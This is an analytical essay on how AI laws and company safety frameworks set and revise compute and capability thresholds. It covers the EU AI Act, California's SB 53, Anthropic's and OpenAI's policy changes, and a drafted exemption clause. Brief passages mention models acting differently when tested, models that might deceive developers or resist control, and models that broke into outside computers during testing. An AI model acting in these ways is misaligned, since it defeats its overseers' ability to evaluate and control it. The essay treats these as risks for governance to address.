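Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds as technology develops. A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law without the full legislative process, though the European Parliament or the member states can block it, normally within three months. The Act sets no date for a review, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that it contains no formula for adjusting the number automatically.

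Pressure to use this power began before the duties took effect. France wanted the Commission to update the threshold urgently, according to MLex, a news service that covers regulation. Independent experts who had helped write the EU's code of practice also called for a higher threshold, as reported in MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Later that month, Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. These supporters may not agree on the new number, because one chosen to spare particular companies could differ a lot from one chosen to identify the most capable models.

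LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities, based on an internal note seen by MLex. The Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, among other items, though it was unclear whether this meant a delay beyond 2026. Reviewing the threshold before the criteria would be unfortunate, because the argument for raising the threshold assumes that the Commission can catch dangerous models below it, and better criteria would help it do so.

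By April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi, and there has been no public sign of a new threshold since. The Commission can reasonably defend waiting because companies need stable rules and the first year of enforcement will teach it a lot about which models deserve attention. But if the largest training runs have kept growing at the earlier rate, the threshold fell by about three quarters relative to them in that year.

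In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the one that sets the threshold. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If the legislature adopted them that year through an ordinary bill, the new threshold would normally apply from January 2028, after another year of growth in training compute. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the threshold from 2027. New York's RAISE Act also has its threshold in the statute, so changing it takes a new law. South Korea's government can change its threshold more easily because it is in the implementing decree.

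The US federal government has tried two more flexible approaches and abandoned both. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and told the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That month, the Commerce Department also issued a rule restricting exports of closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule didn't apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or to closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the effective threshold would have risen whenever someone published a stronger open-weight model. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply.

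This kind of indexing makes some sense for export controls, because a government gains little by restricting a closed model if foreign buyers can download an equally good one. It would work badly for safety duties. An ability to help with cyberattacks doesn't become harmless because it is freely available, and a single company could have raised the threshold for everyone by publishing one powerful model.

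| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the member states can block |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Legislature | New law, after yearly advice |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Legislature | New law |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Government | New decree |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Commerce Department | Regular updates |
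| US export rule (rescinded) | 10²⁶ | Commerce Department | Also rose with the best open-weight model |

### Strict limits in draft international agreements

Some researchers have drafted international agreements that would forbid training above a certain amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, four of which include a numerical limit. These limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor it from 10²². Al Ramiah and colleagues set the prohibition at 10²⁵. Aguirre set it at 10²⁷, as did Miotti and colleagues, and both proposals would require a licence from 10²⁵. Apertus, trained with 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, would be illegal under Scher and colleagues' proposal but legal under the other three. Llama 3.1 405B would exceed both the 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ limits.

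An error in measuring compute matters more under a strict limit than under existing laws. A developer that overestimates its compute may do some unnecessary paperwork under the AI Act, but under a strict limit it would have to cancel the model. Scher and colleagues also set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for additional training of existing models, to address the concern that companies will keep improving old models with little compute. Two of the proposals cap the speed of a group of chips as well as total training compute, so a country secretly breaking the agreement would need longer to train a dangerous model.

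These limits would probably have to fall over time, because the dangerous abilities they are meant to prevent need less and less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement would eventually fail, because hidden facilities become too small to find. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers that satellites can see. With 1,000 chips, its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days, and 100 chips in about ten months, so a group with a single container could already reach Scher's limit. Proponents of the limit would answer that inspectors should track every new chip from the factory, so that nobody could fill such a container in secret. But hundreds of thousands of existing chips, possibly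 millions, have no publicly known owner, and inspectors would have to find those first.

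## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Large AI companies' safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which require far more judgement than compute thresholds do. Each company writes the thresholds it has to respect, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can revise the thresholds later. Laws such as California's SB 53 require large developers to publish a framework but let them decide most of its content.

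### From a written description to a decision

Companies first describe a capability threshold in a few sentences of prose. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Reasonable people could disagree about how much help is significant.

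To check whether a model has reached a threshold, the company tests for things a weapon-builder would need, such as knowledge of laboratory methods, because it can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue, from all the evidence, that a model is far enough from the threshold. It said that predefined tests can miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

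At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors.

### Why nobody observes the true level

Test results depend on the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, so a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic's first policy therefore required testers to devote 1% of compute to drawing out a model's abilities and to keep a sixfold buffer below the threshold. Anthropic dropped both figures in 2024, partly because the science of testing was too immature to establish how large a buffer should be. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, which Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026)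 lists among the limitations of its assessment.

When a model passes a capability test, the result can be hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

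METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report's February edition didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. By August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model, which it calls Model 2, because its most concrete task-based tests of research ability no longer showed improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

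The remaining measures can give different impressions of how far a model has advanced. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of ability, which is about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates Model 2, which Anthropic may not have trained much in general skills. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the broadly similar Mythos Preview. Someone could therefore call Model 2 a small step or a big one, depending on which measure they cited.

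Outsiders can do little to settle such disputes. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that public information rarely includes exact test conditions, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses their private information.

### When a company can't rule a threshold out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It hadn't established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. They include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and better protection against theft of the model.

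This seems the right way to handle doubt when safeguards are not too burdensome, and Anthropic says these weren't. Anthropic also says its uncertainty weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. A precautionary decision protects the public from one company's model, but it doesn't prove to a sceptical legislator that the danger exists.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the safeguards also had a large gap: from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A later automated search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the other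 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". Estimates of a structural balance are also revised after the fact. In this case the error concerned the safeguards, which should have been much easier to check than the model's abilities.

*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its Astra model, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model down. Critical is the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's framework. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework and had introduced monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20%. Revising the rules just after a model approached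 the top threshold invites suspicion, but OpenAI had also just had a serious security incident, which is a good reason to tighten them.

### A threshold at twice the normal speed

The best-documented dispute over a capability threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up AI development so much that other dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Under the company's policy, the threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress in AI abilities doubles and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

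Progress has doubled, in this sense, when one year brings the improvement that would normally take two. For example, if developers normally use three times as much compute each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined improvement is 9-fold in a year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two, so doubled progress would mean an 81-fold improvement in a single year. Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

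In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97 (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the private version, Anthropic also called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). "Less than two" was a fair description of the central estimate, but it did not show how close that estimate was to two.

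A small revision could change the answer. Suppose an index of ability used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19.7, a factor of 1.97. If someone recalculates the old rate as 9.8 points, the factor becomes 2.01, just above 2. The actual uncertainty is far larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR put the speed-up since October 2025 at about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

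METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. Ajeya Cotra, who read the report on the investigation as a METR colleague of the investigators, thought Anthropic had crossed it by November.

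On 2 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published an assessment of its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The next day Anthropic said that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading.

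Including forecasts in the threshold is useful because evidence of faster progress arrives only after the research that caused it, but forecasts are also harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, given what the threshold is meant to prevent, but the redactions leave the public to trust a forecast by the company that the threshold is supposed to restrain.

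### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic adopted its policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. These revisions changed the substance of a threshold or of what followed from crossing it:

| Version | Earlier requirement | New requirement | Timing | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Stricter safeguards if a model can copy itself and operate independently | More tests and faster preparation | Seven months before Claude Opus 4 | The ability doesn't require ASL-3 safeguards at the level first considered |
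| 2.1, March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers don't depend on theft |
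| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | Carry out company plans, and treat stricter safeguards as recommendations for the industry | Before models reached the higher levels, according to Anthropic | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold covers models that "significantly help" | It covers models that "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Seven weeks before the August risk report's cut-off date | The new wording better fits the danger |
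| 3.4, July 2026 | Unclear whether AI-driven research counts if overall progress is steady | It doesn't count | One week before the same cut-off date | The threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement |

The February 2026 rewrite was the largest change. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the old policy set safeguards for each level of ability and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't meet them. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the automated research threshold, for example, it recommends that developers show convincingly that even teams backed by the most powerful states couldn't use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models for dangerous tendencies and get better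 at finding weaknesses in its safeguards. Unlike the recommendation, which sets a standard that a model can fail, the plan is mostly a list of work that Anthropic can complete without making the model safe.

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change. A company acting alone may be unable to secure itself against the most capable governments, and the old policy had left the safeguards for the highest levels largely undefined. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to satisfy, which would have looked stricter than the change it made but accomplished less. However, it dropped the old commitment just as keeping it was becoming difficult.

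The May 2026 change had a more visible effect. According to The Next Web, the August report said that Anthropic's models might give significant help to the relevant people but didn't meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old one. Mowshowitz thinks that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring every other route to a new weapon.

The July change is easier to defend. Suppose the easy discoveries are gone, so human researchers alone would now make progress at half the former rate, but AI tools double their output and keep overall progress the same as before. Anthropic argues that a steady rate gives little reason to expect runaway improvement, so the threshold shouldn't apply. This reasoning fits the threshold's purpose, although a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI systems for its research and would need to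 monitor them closely.

Other revisions made the policy stricter, mostly in its procedures. Version 2.0 added the first threshold for automated AI research, and version 2.1 added one for help to state weapons programmes. Since February 2026, Anthropic has had to publish a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, an outside expert must review it. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request such a review, but it hadn't used that power by August. Anthropic now discloses much more than it did in 2023 but commits to fewer specific safeguards.

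### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed theirs

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December and called it a "living document". According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". OpenAI replaced this promise in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, the day before it released o3. Under the new version, a model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development.

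The old promise applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so this change was less of a retreat than it might seem. A dangerous model with good enough safeguards could have passed under either version. The framework lost more in precision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, praises the new version for explaining better how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that OpenAI hardly says how certain it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it made the change because safety would increasingly depend on safeguards as models became more capable.

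In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for legal compliance. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under it, so keeping voluntary promises in a different document probably makes them harder to enforce and easier to change. It may also make companies more willing to promise something ambitious.

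Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework describes "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests that should alert the company before a model reaches one. A revision in February 2025 recommended a level of security for each critical capability level and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. A September 2025 revision added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended the framework's treatment of models that might resist human control. These revisions mostly widened the range of dangers the framework covers, but the February version also made some protections depend on what other companies do.

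### If a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains the clearest example of such a clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. OpenAI set four conditions. It must:

- confirm rigorously that the risk has changed
- announce the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
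- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's

This is an escape clause that treats a rival's behaviour as the emergency. OpenAI is not publicly known to have used it. The requirement to announce an adjustment is valuable because other exceptions can pass unnoticed. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold, and the clause has no end date and does not require OpenAI to restore the old safeguards if the rival's behaviour improves.

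The last condition is also weaker than it sounds if several companies adopt it. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, three companies score 8, and a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. Each of the three could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the fourth, so the least careful company would determine the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company could argue that its own contribution to that risk was small.

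Google DeepMind's February 2025 text is less specific. It presents some protections as recommendations for the industry, because they benefit society much less if only one company adopts them, and says that whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether others do. Unlike OpenAI's clause, it doesn't require a rival to have released anything.

Anthropic's earlier policy had a comparable exception in a footnote, which let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Since February 2026 the default has been reversed. Anthropic doesn't commit to the strictest safeguards in general, but promises to delay development or release in two situations once it has a model above the automated research threshold:

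- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if Anthropic has two close competitors and one of them is careless. This is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a firm commitment would matter most. Anthropic would answer that pausing would do little good because the careless company would carry on. It wrote in July that no developer had yet faced this situation. If Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, which must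 describe the competitors and the comparison's role in the decision. That is better disclosure than a simple announcement, although Anthropic may redact the public version.

Anthropic slowed down in November 2026, after declaring the threshold met. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation he wants. The policy allows such a pause in any circumstances, but outsiders can't tell whether it required this one, because that depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

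### Do companies move a threshold when it starts to matter?

Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. He wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons why it shouldn't. He accepts that companies must be able to loosen some rules, since otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he thinks a company should need much better evidence to loosen a rule when a decision is pending, and should sometimes keep its word even at a real disadvantage to itself.

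The timing of Anthropic's changes gives this charge some support. The company narrowed its security standard eight days before the standard first applied to a model, and dropped a promise about future tests seven weeks before it was due. Anthropic gave substantive reasons for both changes. Still, it could have considered in 2024 how many employees were able to steal a model, and it is hard to see what it learned in the final weeks that required a change before the release.

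The companies' best reply is that they knew little when they wrote the early thresholds. When Anthropic drafted its first policy, language models were essentially chat programs, and it had to guess which abilities would be dangerous. Its threshold for models that copy themselves seems to have been a poor guess, and keeping it would have meant spending effort on the wrong problem. Companies also examine a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, so the timing of even honest corrections will tend to look suspicious. Readers can't tell from the dates alone whether a change is a correction or an excuse. The change to the weapons threshold is more troubling because Anthropic raised the required level of ability when its models may already have met the old one.

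Mowshowitz also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold, and there is good evidence for this. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were necessary, and OpenAI slowed Astra because of an ability it couldn't rule out. In November, Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met based on a forecast, although it could have waited for more data or rewritten the definition again. More than three weeks later, on 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current.

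## Applying the fiscal evidence to an AI threshold

Drafters of AI laws can borrow some lessons from budget rules almost unchanged. Others don't carry over, because budgets and AI models differ in who must follow the rule, how much harm a mistake does and how fast the measured quantity changes.

### Where budgets are a poor guide

A parliament that adopts a fiscal rule limits itself and can loosen the rule whenever it has the votes. An AI law limits companies, which can lobby for changes but can't make them. Countries exceeded their deficit limits 47% of the time, but this is weak evidence of how often companies will break an AI law, especially where a regulator can fine them. The fiscal record is a better guide to whether legislators will loosen or delay their own law, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties six days before they were due to start.

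The fiscal record also applies to company safety frameworks, because a company that adopts one is limiting itself. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the three leading developers have all abandoned or sidestepped some of their safety promises in the past two years. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revisions to their frameworks largely support this claim, but Google DeepMind's support it less.

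A government can repay an excess deficit, and Switzerland keeps an account for that purpose. A developer can likewise publish a late report or arrange a late audit, but it can't recall a model once it has published the parameters or someone has stolen them. A duty to catch up therefore works for reports and audits, but not for security or pre-release tests.

Compute is closer to a government's actual spending than to its structural balance, because the operations took place and could be counted, even if people disagree about what belongs in the total. It is harder to know whether a developer has disclosed every relevant training run, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators can't independently confirm this. Capability is much more like the structural balance, because every figure for it is an estimate that later evidence may overturn. *Toward a Global Regime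 for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for pausing AI development, rejects capability tests as the main threshold because they can't cover every risk. The studies of revised budget estimates support similar caution about exempting a developer on the grounds that its model is harmless, since the regulator would have to rely on a capability estimate that may later be revised.

The EU's 3% deficit limit has kept roughly the same meaning for decades because it is a share of GDP. A threshold set in absolute units covers more cases as the quantity it measures grows. In 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category for the largest listed companies, starting at $700 million of shares held by outside investors. According to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), that figure covered about 18% of companies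 at the time and covers 35.4% today. Coverage nearly doubled over two decades as share prices rose, whereas the largest training runs outgrow a compute threshold within months.

The usual fiscal advice to leave a limit alone so that people believe in it therefore doesn't carry over. It still makes sense to decide in advance who may change the number, when and for what purpose. The SEC recorded in 2005 that its category was meant to cover nearly 95% of the market's value, so it could later calculate that a $2 billion threshold would roughly restore that coverage. Supporters of compute thresholds don't agree on a purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that should rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems. *Toward a Global Regime* raises the concern that dangerous abilities will need less and less compute,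 which is a reason to lower the threshold. If a law doesn't state its purpose, a regulator could justify either change.

### A specimen clause

The clause below is for a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The "Office" is the regulator.

1. Before the main training run, the developer estimates the model's total compute and adds 30%. If the result reaches 10²⁶, it notifies the Office before the run starts and then reports its running total every month.
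2. The full duties begin when the estimate itself, without the added 30%, or the running total reaches 10²⁶.
3. The Office may excuse the developer from publishing a safety framework for the model, or from the model's yearly audit, on one of two grounds:
   - An event that the developer didn't cause prevents it from meeting the duty on time, and the Office can confirm the event from another source.
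   - Tests that the Office chose and ran place the model below a published danger level in every area that the law lists.
4. The Office may not excuse anyone from securing the model, testing it for dangerous abilities before release or reporting serious incidents.
5. The developer has to prove its case and pays a fee that covers the cost of checking it. The Office decides within 60 days, using experts who have no financial tie to any developer. If it misses the deadline, the request fails. Members of the legislature may challenge an exemption in court.
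6. All duties continue until the Office grants the request.
7. An exemption ends after six months, or earlier if further training adds more than 1% to the model's compute. A renewal needs a new request and new evidence.
8. Within two weeks of each decision, the Office publishes the model's name, the duty, its reasons and the end date. It may withhold details that would help an attacker, but has to disclose that it has done so.
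9. The developer completes every missed duty within 60 days of the end of the exemption. Otherwise it stops offering and using the model until it has done so.
10. If the Office exempts more than a quarter of the models above the threshold in a year, it reviews the threshold within three months.

The numbers are judgement calls, but each provision addresses a weakness in an existing rule. The requirement for an outside event in point 3 follows the German debt brake, which makes no exception for crises the state caused itself. A developer that promises customers an August release and leaves no time for the audit would not qualify either, because it caused its own emergency.

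This design makes the Office's refusal binding because Colombia's fiscal council could only advise. It lets legislators challenge an exemption because a court case stopped Germany's €60 billion transfer. The Office also runs the tests itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for them. An exemption for low test scores would create the same incentive if developers did the testing.

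The developer bears the burden of proof, as under the EU's AI Act, because it knows the most about the model. But in the EU, a developer has little to lose by making a doubtful request. Halac and Yared suggest charging applicants when a rule-setter can't credibly promise to punish false claims. No plausible fee would deter a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so here the fee would mainly pay for the Office's staff. Treating silence as a refusal keeps the Office from granting exemptions just because it is too busy to respond. This will sometimes deny relief to a developer with a good case, but that developer can still release its model if it meets the ordinary duties.

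Many fiscal escape clauses have no end date, and governments often kept them active for years after the shock had passed. Six months is short by budget standards, but further training can change a model considerably in that time. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a much shorter limit for the opposite kind of exception, a government order to halt a developer's dangerous work. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. In both cases, whoever wants the exception to continue has to act. The support for end dates comes mainly from individual cases, and no one has shown across countries that governments with a fixed end date returned to their limits sooner.

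Publication fills a gap in the AI Act, which doesn't require the Commission to disclose successful rebuttals. The duty in point 9 works like the Swiss repayment deadline, except that a developer that misses the date loses the use of the model. The last point comes from the EU's flexibility clauses, which were each modest but had no limit on their total. A large number of exemptions doesn't prove abuse, but if most of them go to harmless models, the threshold is probably too low.

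### One developer under the specimen clause

Suppose a developer plans a 90-day run on 29,300 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, the run would use 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations. With the 30% error that the European Commission accepts, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.17 × 10²⁶. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance of exceeding a threshold of 10²⁶ is about 31%.

Point 1 requires the developer to notify the Office, and it does so on 1 March 2027. The law fixes the margin at 30% because a developer that could choose its own would claim 10%, get a total of 0.99 × 10²⁶ and not notify. With the fixed margin, developers have to notify once their estimate reaches 0.77 × 10²⁶. Notifying takes little work, since the developer only has to report figures it needs for its own planning.

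The run starts on 1 April. The chips reach 47% utilisation, so the developer could finish about two weeks early. In early May it decides to use the spare time to train on more text, which raises its estimate of the run's total compute to 1.06 × 10²⁶. The full duties begin that day, about seven weeks before the running total passes the threshold on 24 June.

On 1 July the developer requests an exemption, arguing that the model is below the danger level in every listed area. It can't plead an outside event, because it chose to keep training. The Office tests the model during July and August while the developer continues to meet all its duties. If its own safety tests are satisfactory, the developer can release the model before the decision.

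If the Office finds that the model is too good at breaking into computer networks, it refuses the request by 30 August and publishes its reasons. The developer loses its fee and gets no extra time. If the Office grants the request, the developer is exempt from the framework and audit requirements for this model until the end of February 2028. Adding reasoning training in November with 5% of the original compute would end the exemption early. To avoid a gap, the developer has to request a renewal by the end of December, and the Office then tests the model again. Without a renewal, the developer has until the end of April to publish the framework and complete the audit.

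### The same developer under a loose clause

Now suppose the law requires notification only when the estimate itself reaches 10²⁶, lets the Office grant an exemption "where compliance would be disproportionate", and suspends the duties while a request is pending.

In March the developer has nothing to notify the Office about. In May its chip records give an estimate of 1.06 × 10²⁶, but a simpler calculation from the number of parameters gives 0.98 × 10²⁶. Both are within the error margin, so the developer could use the lower figure and never appear in the Office's records.

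Even an honest developer would gain a lot from this clause. It notifies the Office and requests an exemption on 24 June, arguing that the tests would delay its August release. The request suspends its duties immediately. The Office has no deadline and refuses in April 2028, after the public has used the model for eight months. If the developer published the parameters in August, the refusal does almost nothing to reduce the danger. If the Office instead grants the request, competitors may never learn of the exemption, which has no end date and covers the model even after years of further training.

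Suspending duties during the request does the most damage, and a drafter might easily include the suspension as a courtesy to applicants. The word "disproportionate" adds to the problem, but a careful official could interpret it narrowly and still be unable to undo the release.

### How long a grace period should last

A training run takes roughly two to six months, and the release may follow soon after. If the developer above had a 12-month grace period from the day it crossed the threshold, its model could be on the market for ten of those months before any duty applied. The grace period should end before the release, so counting from notification makes more sense. The developer knew on 1 March that it might cross the threshold, which gave it about two months to prepare before the full duties began.

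A company that crosses the threshold for the first time may need longer to find an auditor, and another 90 days for the audit would do little harm. Security and incident-reporting requirements, however, need to apply from the start of the training run, because the models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did so during testing, when a grace period tied to release would still have been running.

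American securities law shows how a grace period can grow. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories* (2026), a listed company currently has to file reports for 12 months before it can enter the category with the strictest duties. In May 2026, the SEC proposed extending this to 60 months. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that Congress had meant lighter duties for new companies to be temporary, while the proposal would make lighter treatment the permanent default for about 81% of companies. The SEC defends the proposal on the grounds that the largest companies, which would keep the full duties, account for 93.5% of the market's value. That reasoning works for investors' money, because small companies hold little of it, but it would be risky for AI, where a small developer's model could still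 be dangerous.

### Separate values for entering and leaving

A company close to a threshold can move back and forth across it every year. To prevent this, the SEC sets a lower value for leaving a category than for entering it. The categories depend mainly on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. They determine how quickly a company files its reports and, in most cases, whether an auditor has to vouch for its financial controls. The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) set the current exit values at 80% of the entry values:

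| Category | Enters at | Leaves below | Left below, before the 2020 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated filer | $75 million | $60 million | $50 million |
| Large accelerated filer | $700 million | $560 million | $500 million |

A separate test lets companies with low revenue leave a category earlier. The SEC raised the exit thresholds because the old ones kept more companies in each category than it had intended. It acknowledged that any gap between the entry and exit thresholds will keep some companies in a category they no longer qualify to enter.

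A lower exit value would also suit California's $500 million revenue condition. Under the current condition, a developer with revenue of $510 million, $490 million and $505 million in successive years would gain, lose and regain its duty to keep a safety framework. If the duty ended only when revenue fell below $400 million, the developer would keep it in all three years.

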